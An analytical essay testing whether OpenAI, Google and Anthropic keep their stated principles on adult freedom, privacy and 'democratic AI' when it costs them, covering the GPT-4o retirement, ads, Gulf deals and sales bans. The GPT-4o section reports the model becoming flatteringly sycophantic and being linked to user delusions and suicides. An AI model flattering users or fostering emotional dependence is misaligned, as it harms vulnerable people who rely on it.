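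But OpenAI missed its December date while it still had an incentive to launch, and it never released the feature. Altman's September post had promised to put teenagers first, so a delay over the age check was consistent with a limit OpenAI had already set. Engineers may also have learned only during those months how hard it was to remove the illegal scenes.

Concern about harm is also hard to separate from financial incentive here, because harm to users had become expensive for OpenAI. By March, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and a financial document for investors listed the lawsuits among the top risks to its business. A company that cared only about money would have seen the same warning in these lawsuits as one that cared about its users.

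Still, OpenAI could have kept minors out another way, by requiring identity documents, which Altman had already called a worthwhile compromise. Documents wouldn't have addressed the worry about emotional dependence, but "treat adults like adults" would seem to let adults decide whether to take that kind of risk. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. None of the reports mentions a finding or an error rate that would lead OpenAI to bring the feature back. Most likely, safety problems delayed adult mode and the weak commercial case ended it.

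### GPT-4o and the rerouting of sensitive chats

GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from May 2024, is a better test than adult mode, which OpenAI itself offered, because many users wanted to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI wanted to move on. Its warm, flattering manner won it devoted fans. According to a Wall Street Journal article on its retirement, carried by To Vima, OpenAI had trained it partly on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two answers. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users. In April 2025, one update made it so sycophantic that OpenAI rolled the update back.

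When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from consumer accounts without notice (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one Reddit post calling this a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes, and that its writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it. Respecting users' choice helped OpenAI keep subscribers, so acting on the principle of user freedom was convenient in this case.

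The next dispute was about what happened inside the chats. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI's tests suggested they follow safety rules more reliably.

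Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered them. After strong reactions, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for single messages on sensitive or emotional topics. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if asked. Users couldn't turn the switching off, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

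This overrode what adults had chosen. But OpenAI had announced the exception weeks before the tests, and Altman had written in August about pushing back on users. The reasoning models presumably also cost more to run, so the change didn't save money on each answer. OpenAI did have a legal reason to act, because in August the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT had sued the company over his death. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and, by its own measurements, cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

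Worried GPT-4o users dominated a live question session with Altman in late October. He said the model was harming some users in ways they didn't want, but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13.

OpenAI (2026) explained the decision by saying that newer models now had better personalities and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The same announcement restated "the principle of treating adults like adults". The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because only users paying at least $20 a month could choose it, and they had to do so in a submenu each time they began a chat. The share must have been higher among users who had the choice, and even 0.1% of all users could amount to hundreds of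 thousands of people.

The fans' protests didn't change the decision this time. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". When Altman appeared on a live podcast in February, the hosts were getting thousands of messages about the model, according to Fortune (2026). He didn't mention the retirement, but he said relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more". One user, Brandon Estrella, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

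Others thought OpenAI had waited too long to drop GPT-4o. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had collected about 300 cases of delusions and said most involved that model. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people the company had briefed.

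OpenAI left that reason out of its public announcement, understandably, since its lawyers would hardly have wanted it to call its own model dangerous with 13 lawsuits pending. Low usage may well have been a real reason too, which would make the announcement incomplete rather than a pretext. But OpenAI didn't treat the danger as urgent for everybody. The model stayed available to outside developers, and business and education customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI. Companies need time to adapt their software, and their staff are probably less likely to fall in love with the model, but OpenAI still gave them more time than the consumers who cared most about it.

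An earlier episode suggests that OpenAI was slower to act on evidence of harm when the remedy would reduce use. This account comes from a New York Times investigation into ChatGPT users who had lost touch with reality, part of which the MIT Media Lab republished. In March 2025, a study by OpenAI and the lab reported troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, which may have been a fair criticism. OpenAI set the idea aside and returned to it only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

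It is debatable whether the freedom principle covers GPT-4o. Altman promised adults wide freedom in how they use OpenAI's tools, which doesn't oblige the company to keep every tool. Software companies retire old versions all the time, and old models take up expensive computers. But OpenAI had twice told GPT-4o's users that their choice mattered, once when it brought the model back and again in October. Both times, keeping the model helped OpenAI retain customers. By February 2026, the model had few fans and OpenAI faced many lawsuits.

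### Privacy in court

OpenAI's longest fight for its users' privacy was against the New York Times, which had sued it for copyright infringement and wanted chats as evidence. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its commitments to users, and in June Altman wrote on X that the world needed something like "AI privilege". District judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in late September.

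The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million chats from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI had proposed that number when the newspapers were asking for 120 million. In the autumn, it offered to hand over only the chats that matched certain search terms, arguing that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. It also publicly accused the Times of invading its users' privacy. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The judges thought removing identifying details and restricting who could read the chats protected users enough.

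OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping users' chats private. People tell ChatGPT things that could identify them even without a name, and those who had deleted a chat had every reason to think it was gone. But the chats might also have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced the newspaper's articles, so withholding them helped OpenAI's defence. Invoking privacy was therefore convenient, and a company that did not care about privacy would have fought just as hard. Altman's comparison with doctors and lawyers also carries less weight than if he had made it before the May order, because by September he was proposing a rule that would have helped OpenAI in a case it was already fighting.

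### Privacy when it costs OpenAI something

Training is one area where privacy conflicts with OpenAI's interests. The company uses consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out, and GPT-4o's popularity came partly from this kind of data. Patients would be surprised if their doctor used their conversations this way. OpenAI could make the setting opt-in, but it would lose much of the data. It has kept the default since Altman's post, which is some evidence that it applies its privacy principle selectively.

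Advertising is less clear-cut. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) noted that ads reached the free version and the Go plan in February 2026, days before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the ads by matching advertisers' products to the topic of the conversation and, for users who allowed personalisation, to their past chats. Advertisers received totals such as views and clicks but couldn't read the chats, and OpenAI promised never to sell them users' data.

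OpenAI kept its principle if privacy means that outsiders can't see the conversation. But suppose a doctor took a fee to give patients whichever company's leaflet suited the symptoms they described. The company would learn nothing about the patients, but most of them would feel that the doctor had misused what they said. The exceptions to privacy that Altman listed in September all concerned serious harm, and he didn't mention advertising. In OpenAI's favour, its ban on ads near topics such as health protects some of the most sensitive chats and presumably costs it money.

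Referrals to the police mostly follow the limits OpenAI had announced. In August 2025, it said it might refer users who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but wasn't referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. In a post the following month, Altman added the rule about contacting parents or the authorities for suicidal teenagers. In November 2026, OpenAI said repeated requests for child sexual abuse material could lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026).

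Referrals are hard to classify as in or against OpenAI's interest. They can spare the company blame for an attack, but users who fear them may confide less, so they are best left out of the score. They do show that OpenAI accepts breaches of confidentiality when it sets the conditions itself, whereas a court set them in the Times case.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's best defence is that it never claimed its principles were absolute. Altman said that they conflicted, explained how he would resolve some of the conflicts and accepted that not everyone would agree. OpenAI had also published its rule for users of doubtful age, its identity checks and its police referrals before most of the decisions in question, so critics can't fairly treat these exceptions as discoveries.

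The defence is strongest where OpenAI had stated how it ranked its principles, as it had for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) repeated the commitment to put teenagers' safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals". The age system then annoyed adults it mistook for teenagers, presumably including some paying customers, but OpenAI kept it. That is some evidence that the ranking constrains the company.

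The results for teenagers are less reassuring. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by October the child-safety group Common Sense Media had tested it and found that its safeguards weren't working as promised. The same month, attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026). Those allegations are unproven, and safeguards can fail even when a company has good intentions.

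The defence has a weakness in the case of adults, because a company that says its principles conflict but doesn't rank them can explain any decision by citing whichever principle fits. OpenAI could have justified launching adult mode by citing freedom, just as it could justify holding it back by citing safety. OpenAI was honest to declare the conflict, but the declaration doesn't help anyone predict its decisions.

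### Scoring the occasions

The table covers decisions about adults' freedom and privacy from August 2025, leaving out the police referrals and the rules for teenagers. "Doubtful" marks decisions that OpenAI can defend with a reasonable reading of its own words.

| Decision | Type of occasion | Followed the principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring GPT-4o, August 2025 | Convenient: kept subscribers | Yes |
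| Announcing adult mode, October 2025 | Convenient: growth and revenue | Yes |
| Resisting the demand for chat logs, 2025–26 | Convenient: helped its legal defence | Yes |
| Rerouting sensitive chats, September 2025 | Costly: users' choice carried legal risk | Doubtful |
| Matching ads to chats, February 2026 | Costly: less targeting, less revenue | Doubtful |
| Withdrawing GPT-4o, February 2026 | Costly: lawsuits and upkeep | Doubtful |
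| Holding back adult mode, March 2026 | Costly: risk to reputation, small returns | Doubtful |
| Keeping training on chats as the default | Costly: less data for training | No |

OpenAI followed its principles on all three convenient occasions, so only the five inconvenient ones are informative. The result depends heavily on how the doubtful cases are counted. If they all count as breaches, OpenAI followed its principles on none of the five occasions, and under the rates assumed in the earlier worked calculation the odds are 58 to 1 in favor of the incentive. If they all count as kept, it followed them on four of the five, and the odds are 576 to 1 in favor of the principle.

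A fairer rule accepts only the exceptions that OpenAI had put in writing beforehand. The rerouting passes because of the September 2 announcement. The hold on adult mode passes narrowly, because Altman had ranked teenagers' safety above adults' freedom and the age check was letting too many minors through. The withdrawal of GPT-4o fails because OpenAI had promised to keep the model, if only "for now", and had published no limit that covered removing it. The ads fail because advertising wasn't among the exceptions to privacy. That makes two out of five, or about 3 to 1 in favour of the principle.

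Even that is generous, because the rerouting, the retirement of GPT-4o and the hold on adult mode weren't independent. All three came from the same worry about emotional attachment and the same kind of lawsuit. If they count as one decision that kept to the principle, the score is one out of three and the odds fall to 1.2 to 1. If they count as one breach, the score is zero out of three and the odds are 11 to 1 for the incentive. Which is right depends mostly on whether the harm that limits an adult's freedom includes harm to himself, a question Altman left open in his September post.

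## "Democratic AI" at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also describes what it builds as "democratic AI". Like its promise to treat adults like adults, the phrase leaves open the case that would cost the company most. It doesn't specify whether OpenAI would turn away a rich, undemocratic government. Google made a similar claim in February 2025, when it dropped a promise not to build weapons.

Such claims can mean that the most advanced AI should come from democratic countries, whoever the customers are, or that a company refuses to sell to undemocratic governments. It is consistent to want American firms to lead the world in aircraft and also to sell planes to monarchies. But a lab that sells only to democracies will have to give up sales much more often than one that only wants democracies to lead.

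### What OpenAI has meant by the phrase

In a Washington Post article on July 25, 2024, Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and said the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian version (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* identified the rivals as China and Russia and found an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. The day before, he had called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" in an interview with Axios (2024). He was clear about who should win, but he didn't say what a government would have to do to count as a democratic customer.

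Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, came closer to a definition in March 2025, when the White House science office was collecting proposals for its AI plan. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) described democratic AI as AI shaped by three principles:

- a free market with fair competition
- freedom for developers and users to direct the tools as they see fit, within common-sense safety standards
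- preventing governments from using AI to "amass power and control their citizens", or to threaten other states

On May 7, 2025, the company launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and offer their citizens a customised ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) repeated the three principles in shorter form and said it wanted to give countries a "clear alternative" to authoritarian AI. In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), Lehane said the world would have to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI.

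The principle about governments makes the phrase "democratic AI" testable, because a government that uses AI to control its citizens plainly fails OpenAI's own definition. Whether a market is free or a user has enough freedom is open to argument.

### What OpenAI asked for in its name

The March submission used the phrase "democratic AI" in making a long list of requests. Lehane wanted American law to keep treating AI training on copyrighted works as fair use. He wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones didn't, the race would be over, and "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". He also asked the federal government to shield companies that voluntarily cooperated with it from state rules on the security of frontier models. By his count, states had introduced 781 AI bills that year.

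He also proposed that the United States coordinate worldwide bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. Data centres in the countries with the best access to American technology might have to exclude Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. Other requests included tax credits and loans for data centres, and faster approval of AI tools for government use, a process that took 12 to 18 months under existing rules. In June, OpenAI (2025) used the phrase again in a paper on energy, noting that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors the year before.

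Fortune's David Meyer headlined his article on the submission *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had startled the industry that January, to justify policies they had lobbied for before the lab was widely known. This timing suggests that OpenAI started with the policies and found the reason later, as in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. The argument could still be right, since a new rival can strengthen an old case.

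Most of these requests would have helped OpenAI whether or not they helped democracy, so they were convenient occasions to appeal to it. The request to bar China from American AI could in theory have lost OpenAI customers, but the Chinese government was already blocking ChatGPT.

It is also odd to invoke democracy against laws that elected legislatures pass. Lehane listed state bills among China's advantages and wanted Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms. His examples of restrictive copyright regimes were the European Union and Britain. He acknowledged that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, which is also elected, and fifty sets of rules may well be a burden. Still, "democratic" in the submission refers more to where a developer is based and how freely it can work than to voters' say over what it may do.

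### Which countries could buy

The submission sorted countries into three tiers. The first was for American allies and for countries that committed to democratic AI principles by using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". The second was only for countries with a history of letting American chips or designs leak to China and its partners. The third, which would get nothing, was China and a small group of countries aligned with it.

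An autocracy that is friendly to the United States and guards its chips well doesn't clearly fit any tier of this scheme. It hasn't let chips leak, so it doesn't belong in tier two, and it isn't aligned with China. That leaves tier one, which it can enter as an ally even if its citizens gain no freedoms. Lehane described the total market as the whole world except China and "its few allies". He described the market OpenAI could actually serve as the countries that preferred to build on "democratic rails", but a government can prefer American suppliers without holding elections.

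One proposed safeguard would have been harder for such a government to meet. Lehane suggested that data centres in tier one countries might be barred from supporting the military or intelligence missions of "human rights violators", but he didn't say who would decide which governments those were.

### The data centre in Abu Dhabi

About two weeks after launching OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates. *Introducing Stargate UAE* described a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In return, the Emirates would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States. OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values", and Lehane told Fox Business in *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* that the project was a chance to innovate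 on "democratic rails". Altman's own statement, published on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, in *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), referred to "allies and partners".

The Emirates has no elected government. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* noted that Freedom House had just ranked the country among the worst for political rights, and that Human Rights Watch had reported scores of people jailed under laws used against critics. Jan Völkel, a political scientist who follows the region, told the magazine that the country had invested in AI partly for "more efficient online surveillance" of journalists and critics. OpenAI declined to comment.

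G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, pays for the data centre, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle run it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project in the United States, and that holds a stake in Anthropic.

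In a document on security for the programme, OpenAI promised that nobody would get access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it would review the risks before deploying each new model abroad. It also said the world's most advanced AI infrastructure should stay in America. These conditions protect OpenAI's technology from theft and misuse by outsiders but don't limit what the host government may do with the service it has paid for, although OpenAI's ordinary usage rules do.

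By May 2026, the first advanced chips had arrived and Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, expected the first 200 megawatts "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In early November, UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described that capacity as planned. The cluster is to be part of a campus of up to five gigawatts, which would use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

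The partnership has also moved into government. On November 2, 2026, Altman was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models, and the sovereign fund Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments. A five-year pact with a G42 subsidiary is meant to spread AI through government, business and education. The Abu Dhabi government will also turn some of its regulations into a form AI can read, so officials can check permit applications faster. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) quoted Altman as saying the emirate was "setting a bold, global standard".

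The only pilot so far is on food imports, as Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* pointed out. Officials make the final decisions, and each assessment is linked to the regulation behind it. It is hard to see how checking food imports would help anyone suppress dissent, and citizens of an autocracy benefit from quick permits too. It would be different if the same system later handled residence permits or licences for journalists.

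OpenAI was also raising money in the Gulf at the time. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) cited a Reuters report that MGX was among the investors whose commitments OpenAI wanted before Anthropic's stock market debut, expected in mid-November. Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) put the possible round at $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI would have lost a customer, a site and an investor by turning down the Emirates, so following a rule against selling to autocracies would clearly have gone against its interests.

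### The argument about Chinese systems

OpenAI's best defence is that the Emirates would have bought advanced AI anyway, from China if not from American companies. China would then supply the models, the chips and eventually the surveillance, and neither the US government nor American companies would have any influence over how they are used.

There is some evidence for this. Valentin Weber, who studies China's export of surveillance technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Computer Weekly that American involvement would reduce the adoption of Chinese technology in the Emirates. The magazine also reported that organisations across the region were already using Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, because local rules kept them from sending data abroad and they could run open models on their own machines. A data centre inside the country lets organisations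 there use American models without sending data abroad. A year later, Al Otaiba said that the Emirates was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging.

The same evidence suggests that the effect is limited. Weber expected the Chinese technology already in the country's surveillance systems to stay there for some time. G42 had cut its ties with Huawei in 2024 to satisfy Microsoft, which was investing $1.5 billion in it, so the Emirates had started to side with the US before OpenAI arrived. One engineer working there thought that OpenAI had to build locally because it was losing business in lucrative sectors such as banking, so the obstacle to American influence was also an obstacle to OpenAI's sales.

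The larger problem is that the argument shows at most that an American supplier is better than a Chinese one, not that the result is democratic. The head of a political consultancy, who was fairly relaxed about the country's politics, told the magazine that OpenAI's service would be adjusted to local requirements, so that "any restriction to free speech that applies today would also apply to OpenAI".

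The argument would also justify selling to almost anyone, since China is willing to sell to almost anyone. For it to work as a principle, OpenAI would have to name uses or customers it would refuse even if China then made the sale.

### OpenAI's limits of July 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on July 8, introduced principles for its work with security services and the police, including its existing agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said that it would "prioritize partners who share our values". It conceded that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and said that strategic alignment shouldn't settle such cases by itself. It would also consider the protection of individual rights, the strength of the legal system and the risks of the particular project.

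This is a much more honest account of the Emirati case than "democratic rails", although it came more than a year after the deal. It also adds limits on use for all partners. OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance, the evasion of legal oversight, or decisions about people's rights or the use of force made without proper human judgement. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had told Amnesty International in a letter that its ban on mass domestic surveillance covered all users of its services.

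The definitions may be weak where they matter most, though. OpenAI's ban on surveillance covers collecting information in an "unauthorized or unconstrained" way and retaliating against people for the "lawful exercise of rights". In a country where criticising the rulers is a crime, the government can authorise its own surveillance, and its critics may not be exercising any right that local law recognises. OpenAI could answer that its principles also refer to human rights and international law, but the text doesn't settle which standard would prevail in a dispute with a paying government.

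### Google's pledge and its removal

Google removed an older promise when it made its claim about democracy. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed four things Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

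That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. Because of the missing certifications, Google probably gave up less than the full $10 billion. But the Maven decision also cost it some military business, and in both cases it was following a rule it had just published or was about to publish.

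On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of things it wouldn't build from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments that shared these values to work together on AI that would, among other things, support national security. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

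This makes sense as a reason for dropping the ban on weapons. A democracy has to be able to defend itself, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine many people who once opposed military work had come to think that refusing it helps the aggressor. But it doesn't explain why Google also dropped the ban on surveillance. That ban covered only surveillance that violated international norms, which a democracy that respects human rights shouldn't need. Google could have dropped only the weapons ban and given the same reason.

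Google's later contracts with the American military don't show whether it takes the claim about democracies seriously, because the United States is a democracy and the contracts fit either meaning of the claim. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December, it made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a service for its roughly three million staff that began with unclassified work. In December 2022, while the list was still in force, Google had won a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The list therefore left room for a good deal of military business, and removing it mattered mainly for work closer to weapons.

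Google's work in Saudi Arabia is a better test of its commitment to democratic values. Google opened data centres in Dammam in November 2023, although human rights organisations had asked it two years earlier to halt the project because they feared the government would access people's data. Google said it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and acted on it, but it didn't publish the assessment. In October 2024, it announced a partnership to build an AI hub near Dammam with the Public Investment Fund, whose chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Google kept the partnership after Hassabis and Manyika called, three months later, for cooperation among governments that share the values of freedom and human rights.

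A defender could say that Saudi hospitals and banks are entitled to good software, and that Google's presence keeps the country on American technology. This is the same defence as OpenAI's and has the same limits.

### Which version the texts support

None of these texts commits its company to selling only to democracies, and the closest is OpenAI's from 2026.

| Text | Should democracies lead? | Who may buy? |
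|---|---|---|
| Altman's article, July 2024 | Yes, in a US-led coalition | No rule for customers |
| OpenAI's White House submission, March 2025 | Yes, with America first | Everyone except China and its few allies, with conditions |
| OpenAI for Countries, May 2025 | Yes | Countries that prefer "democratic rails" |
| OpenAI's security principles, July 2026 | Yes | Partners who share its values first, others case by case |
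| Google's post, February 2025 | Yes | No rule, though partners should share its values |

If the companies meant only that democracies should lead, then Stargate UAE is consistent with what OpenAI said. An American company runs the system, Emirati money helps to pay for data centres in the United States, and China loses some ground. But this version of the principle has required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI so far. That could change if cheap energy made the Abu Dhabi campus a better place for OpenAI's most advanced systems than any American site, because OpenAI has promised to keep those systems in America.

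If the companies meant that their technology shouldn't strengthen autocratic governments, the record looks worse. OpenAI's definition includes preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens, and its first international partner was a government with a record of doing something close to that without AI. The November deals shouldn't count as a separate breach, because they follow from the 2025 partnership. That leaves one case for OpenAI and one for Google, in Saudi Arabia, where following the principle would have cost the company business, and neither turned the business down. One case each is weak evidence, favoring the incentive explanation by only a little over 2 to 1 at the rates assumed in the worked calculation.

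### What they have declined to sell

OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking access to its API from there. This cost it some business, though probably not much. The list of foreign governments to which it gave special access to its cyber defence tools in mid-2026 is more interesting. OpenAI named Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, along with a partnership with Britain. All are democracies. The Emirates isn't among them, though it may never have asked, or it may get access later.

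Google's refusals go back to 2010, when it stopped censoring its search results in mainland China and moved the service to Hong Kong, losing most of a huge market. This is the best evidence that Google has ever put freedom ahead of revenue, though a hacking attack from China was part of the reason. By 2018, it was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which it abandoned after employees and politicians protested. Its refusals under the 2018 list affected the American military, so they did not depend on whether the customer was a democracy.

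Neither company appears to have publicly refused a government for being undemocratic, outside China and countries under American sanctions, though they may have done so privately. OpenAI says its decisions on security partnerships will build up "case law", but it has promised to share it only within the company. If OpenAI ever turned down the Emirati police, that would be the strongest evidence in its favour, but outsiders would probably never hear about it.

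## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and its Gulf investors

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI or Google in refusing customers because of the government behind them. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced that companies under Chinese control could no longer use its Claude models, wherever they operated. Its terms already excluded China and certain other "unsupported regions", but Chinese companies had kept their access through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule covers any company whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

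Anthropic justified the ban by citing its commitment to making sure that powerful AI advances "democratic interests". It argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, whatever its managers want and wherever its offices are. A subsidiary abroad could therefore use Claude to build things that end up serving the Chinese military.

### What the ban cost

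An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The rule might affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, and it also applied to customers who reached Claude through a cloud provider. The Decoder reported that the executive expected some of the business to go to competitors. Anthropic therefore acted without any assurance that they would adopt a similar rule.

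Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked on AI at international firms in China, told AFP in a report carried by RTÉ that the ban's immediate commercial effect "may be modest". He said American providers already had trouble operating in China and the affected companies had been choosing Chinese AI anyway.

The two estimates are compatible. In February 2026, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion and said the figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. If growth was steady, run-rate revenue was a little over $5 billion when the ban began, and a loss of $300 million would have been about 6% of that. Growth would have replaced the lost revenue in less than ten days, though Anthropic would have kept losing the money every year afterwards.

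The ban also benefited Anthropic, as the company itself mentioned. Chinese firms could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and then compete with American companies. A lab that cared only about its market position would have had a reason to shut them out.

A lab that just wanted to hold back competitors could have barred only AI developers. Anthropic barred every Chinese-owned company, including any that sold shoes or ran warehouses and would never have built a rival to Claude. Barring these companies had no obvious commercial benefit, so the ban still counts as a case where acting on a principle cost Anthropic money, though fairly little.

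### The memo on Gulf money

Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told his staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and reported on it in July 2025.

Amodei's main argument was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He accepted that the money would enrich dictators and called this "a real downside". But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

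Amodei limited Anthropic to accepting a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", a phrase The American Bazaar also quotes. The investors would get a share of the profits but no say in the company. He still opposed large AI data centres in the region because they would put the technology itself within reach of authoritarian governments.

Amodei also thought the limits might fail because investors who might join later rounds would have "some soft power" over Anthropic, making their requests harder to refuse. He worried that raising the largest sums might require further concessions. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making any, and to "hold firm if they ask".

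Amodei's message defended the decision against a charge of hypocrisy that he expected from the press, which he called "very stupid". Anthropic had wanted a rule to stop AI companies from getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East", but no such rule had held. Amodei argued that it was consistent to want a ban on everyone and, once that had failed and others were going ahead, to reluctantly do the same.

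This sort of document could expose a pretext, but this one doesn't. Amodei told his staff that the reason was money, and he described the disadvantages, including one that critics might not have thought of. Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out. Amodei considered the objections, which people tend to stop short of in Kunda's account, but he answered each one in the way that allowed the fundraising to continue.

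### Who invested

The message looked like a reversal because Anthropic had turned down Gulf money before. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for the stake of about 8% that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, as The Block noted, and one of them said that Anthropic's executives had cited national security.

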